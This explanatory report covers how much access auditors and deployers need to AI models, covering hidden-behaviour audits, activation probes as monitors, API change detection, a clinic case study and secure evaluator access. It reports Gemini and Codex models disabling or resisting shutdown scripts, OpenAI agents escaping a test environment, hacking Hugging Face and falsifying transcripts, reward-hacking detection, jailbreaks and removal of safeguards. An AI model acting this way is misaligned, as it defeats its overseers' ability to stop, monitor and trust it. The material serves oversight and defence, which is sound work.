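AuditBench directly tests how much post-training matters, because its four groups of models have the same hidden behaviours and differ only in how Sheshadri and colleagues trained them. Across all the tools, the auditing agent succeeded in an average of 51.3% of runs on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest.

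Changing only the fine-tuning lowered the success rate by 29 points, which is a strong reason not to assume that a success rate will hold for Claude or GPT. Nobody knows which of the four groups a closed model most resembles. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore recommend testing tools on many kinds of trained model. They also released versions based on Qwen 3 14B, but their main results come from Llama alone. They warn that the tools may perform differently on other models.

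Results vary between model families too. In Cyberey and colleagues' credit audit, steering worked on all four models, but the largest gender gap was about four times the smallest. An auditor who had tested only one model would have had little idea how large the bias was in the others.

Safeguards differ even more. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple attacks got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, 64% to 100% of the time. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which has an interest in that comparison, but a difference this large makes it hard to draw conclusions about one company's safeguards from another's.

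Findings can also fail to transfer between two closed models. Google DeepMind studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script about to shut it down while it was solving math problems. The chain of thought suggested that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied. Palisade, another research group, later tried the same fix on OpenAI's Codex models, and some of them still occasionally resisted. Google DeepMind couldn't find out why, because the Codex models were closed to them.

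The explanation that was right for Gemini didn't fully account for Codex. But the same method, forming a guess from the model's behaviour and then changing the prompt to test it, worked on both and exposed the difference.

### Long reasoning and agents

Most white-box methods explain a single pass through the network, such as the one that produces "approve" or "reject". An agent that fixes a software bug may write 100,000 tokens, call dozens of tools and read their results before it takes the action researchers want to explain. Google DeepMind found that most existing interpretability methods struggle with large models, complicated environments and long chains of thought. Belinkov (2025) likewise notes in *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability* that current methods focus on simple tasks and small models.

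Sampling is part of the difficulty, because each randomly drawn token affects everything that follows. Gradients don't pass through a random draw, so a researcher can't compute how a small change in an early activation would alter the final answer. Patching one activation may change the model's line of reasoning completely. There are also many more places to patch, with six million in a 60-layer model with a 100,000-token transcript, compared with 9,600 in the bank's model with a 300-token prompt.

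Google DeepMind describes a method that works on whole sentences instead. The researcher cuts the chain of thought off just before a sentence *s*, lets the model finish it 100 times, and records how often the final answer is right. The researcher then does the same from just after the sentence. If *c* is the reasoning before *s*, the sentence's importance is

$$I(s)=P(\text{right}\mid c,s)-P(\text{right}\mid c)$$

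If the model reaches the right answer 40 times out of 100 without a given sentence and 75 times with it, the sentence raised the chance of success by about 35 percentage points. A chain of 500 sentences has 501 places to cut, so measuring all of them at 100 completions each takes 50,100 completions.

The method requires a model that will continue from a partly written chain of thought, but it doesn't require access to activations. Anyone running an open-weight reasoning model can have it continue this way, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's ordinary customers don't even see the full chain. The method could therefore transfer easily to closed models if the companies allowed it. Google DeepMind's team thinks progress on reasoning models is achievable but considers the general problem unsolved.

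Closed models may also come to differ from open ones if they are trained on feedback from their own users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could pull ahead by running reinforcement learning directly on this feedback. A model trained this way might pick up habits that have no equivalent in an open model.

### What academics can afford to run

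Downloading a large model is free, but running it is expensive. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At the usual two bytes each, the weights take up 2.2 terabytes:

$$1.1\times10^{12}\ \text{parameters}\times 2\ \text{bytes}=2.2\times10^{12}\ \text{bytes}$$

A high-end chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can easily hold an 8-billion-parameter model. Ergo needs at least 28 such chips, which means four standard eight-chip servers. It uses only about 55 billion of its parameters for any one token, which speeds up the calculation, but all its parameters have to be in memory because different tokens use different ones. At $2 per chip per hour, the four servers cost about $1,500 a day.

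Storing each parameter in half a byte would cut the requirement to seven chips, but this rounds the weights, so the researcher would be studying a slightly different network. Training every weight takes much more memory than running the model. Standard methods need about 16 bytes per parameter, or about 220 chips for Ergo. Researchers often train a small set of added weights instead, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with Llama.

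Saved activations also take up storage space. In a model with 60 layers and a residual stream of 8,000 numbers, the activations for one token take up nearly a megabyte, and those for a 100,000-token transcript take up 96 gigabytes. Researchers studying a thousand such transcripts would have to discard most of the activations or choose in advance which layers and positions to keep.

Shared services reduce these costs. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project based at Northeastern University and funded by the US National Science Foundation, keeps open-weight models loaded on servers that many researchers use. A researcher uses a programming library called NNsight to write an experiment on an ordinary computer. The experiment might run a model on a loan application, replace the activation at layer 10 with a saved one, and return the logits for "approve" and "reject". NNsight sends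 the instructions to the server, which makes the change as the model runs and returns only the requested numbers.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets students study the internals of large open-weight models that their university couldn't run itself. They can study only the models NDIF hosts, and because they share the hardware, experiments with millions of interventions remain difficult. NDIF also can't host a closed model unless the developer supplies the weights.

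### Which findings to rely on

Findings about methods are more likely to carry over from open-weight models to closed ones than findings about one model's behaviour. The finding that gradients show which facts a decision depends on better than the logit lens does could well hold for another model. But the finding that Llama 3.1 rates women as 5.1 points less likely to be a bad credit risk is almost no evidence of how GPT-6.2 Astra would rate them. Google DeepMind similarly says of its own field that when researchers study a model very different from the ones they ultimately care about, most of what they learn about that model isn't directly useful, but they do learn which methods work.

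Even a claim about methods needs support from more than one kind of model. In AuditBench, white-box tools helped auditors with one group of models and hindered them with others, so anyone who had tested only the first group could have wrongly concluded that activation oracles help auditors in general. The new task should also resemble the one on which the method was tested, because a method that explains a one-word loan decision may be no use for a two-hour coding job.

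Some findings about behaviour transfer to closed models in a weaker form. If an open model learns to recognise tests, developers of closed models have good reason to check theirs for the same ability, but they can't assume their models recognise tests at the same rate.

The bank should therefore discard its list of neurons and its estimate of the nationality gap, but keep what it learned about testing. For example, giving applicants' names and home towns can reveal a bias that stating their nationality misses. The bank needs only an API key to run that test on the new model.

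## What access does a team need to build a safe product?

Suppose a clinic wants an assistant for the messages patients send through its website. A language model labels each message "urgent" or "routine" and drafts a reply from the clinic's leaflets, and a nurse edits or approves the draft. The clinic gets 300 messages a day, about nine of them urgent. (All figures about the clinic are invented.) The clinic needs to find failures before patients do, fix them, notice new ones, and explain what happened if a patient comes to harm. It doesn't need a theory of how the model works.

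The clinic could use a closed model through its developer's API, pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model, or run an open-weight or fully open model on its own hardware.

| | Closed API | Hosted open-weight model | Self-hosted weights | Self-hosted, fully open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Outputs | Outputs, and whether they match the published weights | Outputs, activations, effects of tampering | Also whether test questions were in the training data |
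| Fix | Prompt, documents, filters; fine-tuning if sold | The same, with the option of fine-tuning elsewhere | Anything, including the weights | Also retrain from an earlier checkpoint |
| Monitor | Inputs, outputs, tool calls | The same, sometimes with log-probabilities | Activations as well | Activations as well |
| Prove after an incident | What went in and came out | The same, with replays on a copy of the weights | Exactly which weights ran | Also what the model trained on |
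| Safeguards to supply | Those specific to the product | Those, plus any filters the host lacks | All of them | All of them |

### Who supplies the safeguards

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that some developers who use these open-weight models will need extra safeguards to match the protections built into OpenAI's API and products. The two models resisted known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model, but were generally worse at following the system prompt when a user tried to override it. If the clinic's system prompt forbids advice on changing a dose, a persistent patient would probably have a better chance of getting that advice from gpt-oss than from o4-mini. The clinic could add a program that holds back any draft mentioning a dose.

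OpenAI advises developers to filter the gpt-oss models' chain of thought, too, before showing it to users. As with o1, OpenAI did not train these models to keep their reasoning within its content policies, so the reasoning can contain false or unsuitable statements.

Developers who choose open weights are also responsible for fixing the model. If someone finds a new jailbreak, the developer of a closed model can block it for every customer at once. OpenAI can't do this for copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded, so the clinic would have to hear about the problem and fix its own copy. It could fine-tune the model against the attack, then repeat its other tests in case the training changed other behavior. A customer of a closed model may not be able to fine-tune it, since OpenAI is ending its fine-tuning service.

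No provider supplies safeguards for the clinic's particular task. A filter that blocks requests about weapons won't catch the assistant labeling a message about chest pain "routine". The clinic has to test for such errors, decide which records the assistant can open, and have a way to switch it off. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the company itself needed such a switch. Its staff began using a model built for long tasks and saw failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring of whole runs before it restored limited access.

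### Keeping the model the same

Test results apply only to the version the team tested. API providers often sell dated versions that are meant to stay fixed, but the providers eventually retire them, as OpenAI will do with GPT-4.1 in January 2027. The clinic then has to test the replacement. If it has kept 1,000 old messages with the nurses' labels, it can run both versions on them and read the cases where the outputs differ. A self-hosted model has no retirement date. The team can record a cryptographic hash of the weights file, a short code that changes if the file does, to prove later which version it used.

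Providers sometimes change models without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 endpoints, or model addresses, from ten providers over more than four months. Each check requested the log-probabilities of a single token, which can be enough to detect a change to the weights because such a change usually shifts the probabilities slightly even when the top answer stays the same. The checks found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints (about 15%). The method costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older ones. When the researchers asked providers about some of the changes, two replied that they couldn't share details.

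Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Even when a model's weights are public, the host can still change how it runs the model, for example by switching to quantized weights, which are rounded to save memory, or by altering a hidden system prompt.

Frequent checks need a strict threshold, because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 438 false alarms a year if run every hour. Even a real alarm shows only that something changed, so the clinic would rerun its saved messages to find out whether the assistant had become worse.

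The newest closed models don't return log-probabilities, so their customers have to look for changes in the outputs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the parameters haven't changed since monitoring began, and the aim is to reject it correctly with as few tokens as possible.

A host might also secretly use a cheaper model for some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a dishonest host that replaces the declared model with probability *q*. The customer then receives answers from a mixture:

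$$\pi_{\text{served}}(y\mid x)=\bigl(1-q(x)\bigr)\,\pi_{\text{declared}}(y\mid x)+q(x)\,\pi_{\text{other}}(y\mid x)$$

Because *q* can depend on the prompt *x*, a host that recognises test prompts can send them to the real model, so the test prompts have to look like ordinary traffic. If the host replaces 10% of answers, 300 requests will return about 30 from the wrong model. Those answers are hard to recognise because honest hosts also run the same model with different settings and hardware, which can change its answers.

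Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, test for model substitution by using a local copy of the declared model to score how likely the host's answers are. They adjust the temperature in their calculation to fit those answers, which removes much of the harmless variation. They then count the answers that remain very unlikely and compare the count with what legitimate set-ups produce. The test met its false-alarm target on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints and detected 10% substitution with a few hundred requests. API charges came to cents, and the local scoring took a few minutes on a graphics chip.

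Open weights are useful even to a team that never runs its product on them, because they provide a reference copy of the model. Customers of a closed model can detect that it has changed since last month, but without an independent copy, they can't show that it was the advertised model to begin with.

### Confidence scores

The clinic would like the assistant to pass doubtful messages straight to a nurse. With log-probabilities, it can use the probability of the label "routine" as a confidence score. The score is well calibrated if, among messages that get 90%, nurses agree that 90% are routine. To measure this, the clinic sorts its *n* labelled messages into groups with similar scores and computes the expected calibration error:

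$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

where *b* is a group and *n_b* the number of messages in it. A small error can still be dangerous. Suppose 1,500 messages have an average score of 99.8% for "routine", so the clinic expects three of them to be urgent. If the nurses find 12, the accuracy is 99.2%. The calibration error for this group is only 0.6 percentage points, but the model missed four times as many urgent messages as its scores implied.

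Post-training can make calibration worse. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much weaker after post-training. GPT-4 is old, and this result is weak evidence of how well a current model is calibrated, so the clinic has to measure calibration on its own messages.

Poor calibration is often easy to correct. The clinic can divide the logits by a constant that makes the scores fit its labelled messages. With two labels, this doesn't change the order of the messages by score. If the clinic only wants nurses to see the least certain fifth of messages first, it needs the right order, not exact percentages.

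These scores work poorly for whole drafts, because each score covers only one exact wording. They also work poorly for a reasoning model that decides on a label in its chain of thought. Once the model has written "so this is routine", the label has a probability close to 1, no matter how uncertain the earlier reasoning was.

Without log-probabilities, the clinic can ask the model for each message's label ten times and send a nurse any message that gets mixed answers. This costs up to ten times as much and can't distinguish a 1% chance of "urgent" from a 0.1% chance. But it works with any API that samples its answers, including APIs for reasoning models.

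### Probes as cheap monitors

A text monitor is a second language model that reads a product's inputs and outputs, and it may cost as much to run as the main model. A probe, the small classifier described earlier, reads activations that the main model has already computed, so it adds very little computation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that Anthropic's linear probes detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model.

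Google DeepMind now uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best probes were about as accurate as a Gemini 2.5 Flash text monitor and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much.

Kramár and colleagues first had to solve the problem of long prompts. A simple linear probe averages its score over every token, so a short harmful request has little effect on the score when it is inside a large block of harmless code. If the request's ten tokens score +5 and the other 990 score −1, the average is −0.94, which looks safe. Such a probe missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in very long ones. The probe they selected averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, here +5. It missed only 3% of attacks in long prompts.

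The selected probe also wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If a service gets a million requests a day and 100 are attacks, the probe would catch 91 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend using the probe first and sending only uncertain cases to a text monitor. Sending 8% of cases to the monitor gave a lower error rate than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide.

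Deliberate attacks remained a serious weakness. When another model rewrote harmful requests as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. The overall error figures also depend on the weight given to each kind of error. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks. A clinic looking for emergencies would give missed cases much more weight than false alarms, so it couldn't rely on the published ranking of probes.

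A newer probe gives better results on long agent sessions. Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI trained it for Beam, the company's 501-billion-parameter model (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). The probe has only about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of the conversation. They trained it on more than a million short passages, which a language model had labelled harmful or harmless.

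The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in new conversations, and a text monitor using Kimi K3 caught 72.7%, with thresholds set to flag 5% of harmless validation conversations. But they flagged nearly the same share of conversations that contained something harmful (94.1% and 92.6%). The probe's main advantage was in finding the harmful part, which helps a company stop one reply without ending the whole session. The probe raised false alarms in 0.56% of harmless real coding sessions and Kimi K3 in 0.03%, although the two methods processed the sessions differently.

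Alfano and colleagues also replayed successful attacks on Beam that an automated attacker had found. The probe reduced the share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker had found these attacks without the probe in place, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would work if the attacker could adapt to it. Running the probe on an extra chip slowed Beam by just 0.6% with 64 users, but it raised the number of chips from four to five.

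A team that hosts its own weights can now build such a monitor with existing software. Servers process pieces of many conversations together, so the software has to track which activations belong to which user. *Undercurrent* (2026) does this for vLLM, a popular program for running open models. A probe can stop a reply midway, and the team can choose whether replies continue if the probe breaks. The team has to supply its own trained probes. Goodfire, an interpretability company, sells Silico, which has a version for language models. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when an agent is cheating on its task.

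One commercial use is similar to what the clinic needs. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, an interview with Goodfire staff, describes how the Japanese company Rakuten uses a model's internals to find personal data in messages before they reach other providers. Rakuten couldn't train the detector on real customers' data, so it used synthetic examples. The detector also had to work in both English and Japanese.

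Customers of a closed model can't run probes on it, but they may benefit from the probes its developer runs. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI uses activation classifiers to inspect its models at every token. But the clinic couldn't choose such a classifier's threshold or have it detect missed emergencies.

Probes may become more important for products that act on their own. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As this ability grows, a monitor that reads only text could miss more of the model's reasoning. This matters much less for the clinic's assistant, whose work a nurse checks, than for an agent that runs unattended for hours.

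### What a deployer can reconstruct after a failure

Suppose the assistant drafts a message telling a patient to keep taking a blood thinner before an operation, and a nurse approves it by mistake. The clinic finds that the draft relied on an old leaflet. If the clinic logged the full prompt, including the leaflet, it can replay the request 100 times with the old leaflet and 100 times with the new one, without needing the model's weights. If the error appears 92 times with the old leaflet and never with the new one, the leaflet was the cause. If it appears about 40 times with each, the clinic should look at its system prompt or the model.

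The replay depends on records that can disappear quickly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank evidence by how soon it is lost. Activations are lost first, often before the request is finished. The assembled prompt is usually lost with the request unless the deployer saves it. Logs last longer, while document stores change as people update them. Weights and training data last longest, but the deployer of a closed model can't access them. The clinic therefore has to decide what to save before anything goes wrong.

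Dehghantanha and Homayoun invent a case in which a financial assistant promotes a fraudulent product. The firm can use its own records to rule out two explanations, because a suspicious document doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself and the checks on transactions ran as configured. Only the model's provider can trace the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore assign medium confidence to the firm's conclusion and high confidence to the provider's. They haven't tested their procedure on real investigations, and they caution that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate even with full access.

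A replay is also weak evidence if the provider has changed the model since the incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable record of which model, settings and documents produced an answer. A version name in an API response is only a claim by the provider. A team that hosts the model itself can create most of this record by logging the hash of the weights with each answer.

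Any team whose agent can run commands should send its logs to a system where the agent can't edit them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts how METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had about 1,300 transcripts and a message board that the agents had used, but couldn't query the main model. METR found that the agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts and had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated.

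The law may also require such records. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must log events automatically, and deployers must report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Why companies choose open weights

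In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American startups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The companies chose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise, and better understanding of the model was not among their reasons.

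The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

The strength of the objection depends partly on where the model runs. A company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers doesn't have to send its customers' data to China. But the model could still contain behaviour that its developer planted, and the AuditBench experiments suggest that auditors often miss planted behaviour even when they have the weights. The weak safeguards that Anthropic's researchers found in GLM-5.3 are a more ordinary problem, which a company can reduce with its own filters.

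The case for open weights is strongest for companies that need control, because a supplier can't change or withdraw a file the company already has, or raise its price. The cost per message depends on volume. The larger gpt-oss model fits on one 80-gigabyte chip, which costs about $17,500 a year at $2 an hour. For the clinic's 110,000 messages a year, that is 16 cents each, before paying anyone to maintain the system. A company with 100 times as many messages could spread the cost of each chip over far more of them.

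A company can make any model it builds on easier to replace by keeping its prompts, test messages and filters separate from the model. Fine-tuning makes replacement harder, because the company has to repeat the work on the next model.

### The clinic's decision

The clinic can now list the failures that matter and the least access that addresses each one.

| Failure | Least access | What the clinic does |
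|---|---|---|
| Labels an urgent message "routine" | Black-box | Tests on past urgent messages; a nurse reads every message the same day |
| Drafts wrong medical advice | Black-box | Compares drafts with its leaflets; a nurse approves each one |
| Treats some patients worse | Black-box | Changes only the name or language of a message and compares results |
| Obeys an instruction hidden in a message | Black-box, plus control of the assistant's tools | Tries such attacks; lets the assistant open only the sender's record |
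| Exposes patients' data to the model's provider | None to the model | Removes names first; signs a contract covering the data |
| Gets worse after a silent change | Black-box; log-probabilities make checks cheaper | Uses a dated version and reruns saved messages every week |
| Causes harm that nobody can explain | The clinic's own logs | Saves the full prompt, version, draft and nurse's edits |

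Black-box testing is enough for the first three failures because they are visible in the output, the clinic can test on thousands of its own messages, and a nurse can catch an error before it harms anyone. Access to the weights would help explain some of these errors, but the clinic can fix most of them by changing a prompt, a leaflet or a filter.

If the assistant labels 600 past urgent messages correctly, its error rate on urgent messages could still be as high as 0.5%, by the rule for rare failures. The clinic gets about 3,300 urgent messages a year, so the assistant could miss about 16 of them. Access to the weights wouldn't remove this uncertainty, because no current white-box method can show that a model will never make such a mistake. The clinic therefore needs a nurse to read every message the same day, which limits the harm whichever model it uses.

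The clinic should therefore use a dated version of a closed model if it can get a contract that protects patient data. Otherwise, it should host an open-weight model itself and budget for the necessary filters, updates and staff. A fully open model would help the clinic trace a false medical claim to the training data, but correcting the leaflet or the prompt is usually quicker.

The decision would change if the clinic wanted the assistant to send replies or renew prescriptions without a nurse. A rare error could then reach a patient directly, and an attacker would have more to gain from a hidden instruction. The clinic would first need firm limits on what the assistant can do, such as a program that blocks any prescription a doctor hasn't already approved. A probe could be a useful extra monitor, but the clinic would have to train it on its own emergencies. At nine urgent messages a day,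 collecting 10,000 examples would take about three years.

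## How can deep access be given without losing the model or enabling misuse?

The clinic can do most of its testing through an ordinary API, but an outside evaluator who suspects that a closed model is hiding an ability may need to fine-tune it or read its activations. The developer then has to weigh the evaluator's possible findings against its own possible losses.

Theft of the weights is the most serious loss. A thief gets the result of the whole training process and can run the model without filters or train it to stop refusing. Trade secrets can leak even if the weights stay safe. A competitor who learns how a developer selects its data or sets up its reinforcement learning could build a similar model. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry such knowledge between them.

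An evaluator, or anyone who steals the evaluator's password, could also misuse a model provided without safeguards. In August 2025, attackers stole the access tokens of a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used them to copy large amounts of customer data. Testing safety filters is also risky because a good test produces a list of prompts that get past the filter. If the list leaks, attackers can use it until the developer fixes the filter.

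Hosting outsiders also takes staff time, because someone has to set up accounts, supervise the work and check what leaves the building. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company may have few people who know how to do this, and that they may be busy.

### Which access raises which risk

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. They wrote it for RUSI, a British defence think tank, after three workshops and consultations that involved 39 experts in all. "High" means the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means it helps substantially, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The table gives some of their ratings, with a dash where they gave none.

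| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering with it | Getting past safeguards | Use for real-world harm | Accidental leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low |
| Read the internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High |
| Change the internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium |
| See training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
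| See internal test results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Access that allows changes to a model's internals is the most dangerous kind overall. Stolen passwords and accounts left open after work ends make every other risk worse.

A developer needs to know how much an evaluator's access adds to what customers already have, which the ratings don't measure. Queries are rated "high" for getting past safeguards, but letting an evaluator query a version the developer already sells access to adds very little risk. The row for reading internals also combines activations with weights. It is rated "high" for theft because someone could copy the weights directly, which an auditor who reads activations on the developer's servers can't do. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. Google supported the project, which covers only closed models.

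### Publishing the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives everyone white-box access, including people it would never approve as evaluators, and can't take it back. Sharing copies with a limited group can end the same way. In 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. If 100 groups hold a copy and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is

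$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$$

Supporters of release have good arguments. Most of the white-box experiments described earlier used open-weight models, and many of the researchers could not have done the work otherwise. The UK AI Security Institute also lists private hosting and adaptation to particular tasks among the benefits. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument is that open models prevent a concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Open models also help defenders, because a small team can search its own software for flaws without a model company's permission.

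The main argument against release is that safeguards are easy to remove. Hurel and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which cheap fine-tuning undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. In the tampering tests described earlier, 16 steps of fine-tuning restored most of the knowledge that developers had tried to suppress. Attackers may not need to remove the safeguards themselves, because people publish "abliterated" copies of open models, edited so that they no longer refuse requests. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, a much more capable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, at about $1,200.

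That low price matters because GLM-5.3 can find and exploit serious software flaws. Anthropic's researchers asked it to build complete attacks on known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release, and the difference could easily be chance. In another test, a researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

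Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is some evidence against an immediate wave of attacks, but weaker evidence about the longer term, because attackers have no reason to reveal which model they used and victims may not discover a break-in for months.

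The added risk also depends on which models are already available. If attackers can download an equally capable model, another release gives them little. The first open-weight model to reach a new level of hacking ability adds the most risk.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In November 2026 Moonshot published the weights of a model that had reached this level, after trying to make it less useful to attackers. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model's hacking ability had risen steadily during post-training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to release but kept ordinary coding tasks.

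Moonshot then tested the effect by having the model try to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. A comparison version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%.

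The removals therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. O'Brien and colleagues got a much larger effect when they filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, which left their model doing no better than guessing. One likely reason is that writing an attack draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. K3.1 Pro was also trained from K3, so filtering the later data couldn't remove what K3 had already learned.

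Moonshot said that open weights should not push hacking ability beyond what closed models already offer, which is a weaker goal than making the model harmless. It also said that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. An independent test by AISI gives this some support. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Mythos 5 dates from June, five months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. But K3.1 Pro was also the first open-weight model to reach that level, so attackers could download a model this capable for the first time.

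The filtering may also be easy to reverse. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can fine-tune the model on security tasks, and Moonshot's comparison doesn't show how much training would recover the lost 9.5 points.

### Running experiments on the developer's servers

A research interface lets evaluators use white-box methods while the weights stay with the developer. The evaluator writes an experiment as a short program and tries it on a small public model. The developer's server then checks the program against a list of permitted operations, runs it on the real model, records the request and returns the result. The National Deep Inference Fabric offers a similar service for open-weight models.

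Keeping the file on the server is not enough, because the results can also reveal weights. If a layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W* to give *y*, the gradient of one output number is a row of that matrix:

$$y=Wx\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x}=W_i$$

For example, if the first output is 2*x*₁ − *x*₂, its gradient is (2, −1), which are the weights that produced it. An evaluator who could request the gradient of every output would have the whole matrix. A complete network is harder to attack because its layers combine in complicated ways, but Charnock and colleagues cite research suggesting that evaluators with activations and gradients might recover parts of a model, or even its weights.

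The developer can reduce this danger by returning only summaries and limiting how much data leaves the server. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, so copying them all under a limit of one gigabyte a day would take more than 15 years. The bank's researcher could still download the effects of all 9,600 patches, which take up about 20 kilobytes. The limit does much less to protect small secrets, such as the hidden dimension, a single number that researchers recovered from token probabilities.

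The evaluator still has to trust that the server ran the right model, carried out the requested operation and didn't add a hidden filter. The developer can also read all the test prompts and could train its next model on them.

Computing power is a modest part of the cost. A model the size of K3 needs at least 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which would cost about $94,000 for four weeks at $2 per chip per hour. Staff time may be a bigger problem, because someone has to check that each new operation doesn't leak weights. A short list of permitted operations is easier to secure, but it prevents the unplanned experiments that interpretability research often needs.

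Commercial services already work this way for one narrow operation, fine-tuning. But Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on any closed model.

### Working inside the company

A developer can also bring evaluators to its offices, which works better than an interface for sharing documents and answering informal questions. The developer screens the visitors, gives them company computers and temporary accounts, and lets them open only the files they need. Confidential papers stay in a reading room. The system records what each visitor opens, and the accounts close automatically when the visit ends. Banks and drug companies use similar precautions with outside inspectors.

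Evaluators on site can ask an engineer why a result looks odd and follow up on the answer the same day. But they depend on the developer to show them the relevant files and the right version of the model. They also remember what they see, so the developer has to rely on confidentiality agreements to protect its trade secrets.

The expense is mostly staff time. If a four-week visit takes all of one engineer's time and half of a security officer's, it uses 30 working days. Charnock and colleagues suggest a single contact person and standard terms, which would reduce the time spent on negotiation but not on supervision.

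METR and Redwood Research worked this way during their six-day investigation at OpenAI, though without being able to query the main model.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. It can keep the weights secret from the evaluator and the test questions secret from the developer. Both sides first inspect the program that will run the test. The chip loads it and produces a signed statement containing the program's hash. Each side checks the statement before sending the key to its encrypted data. The program then runs the model on the questions and releases only the results that both sides agreed to share, such as a score.

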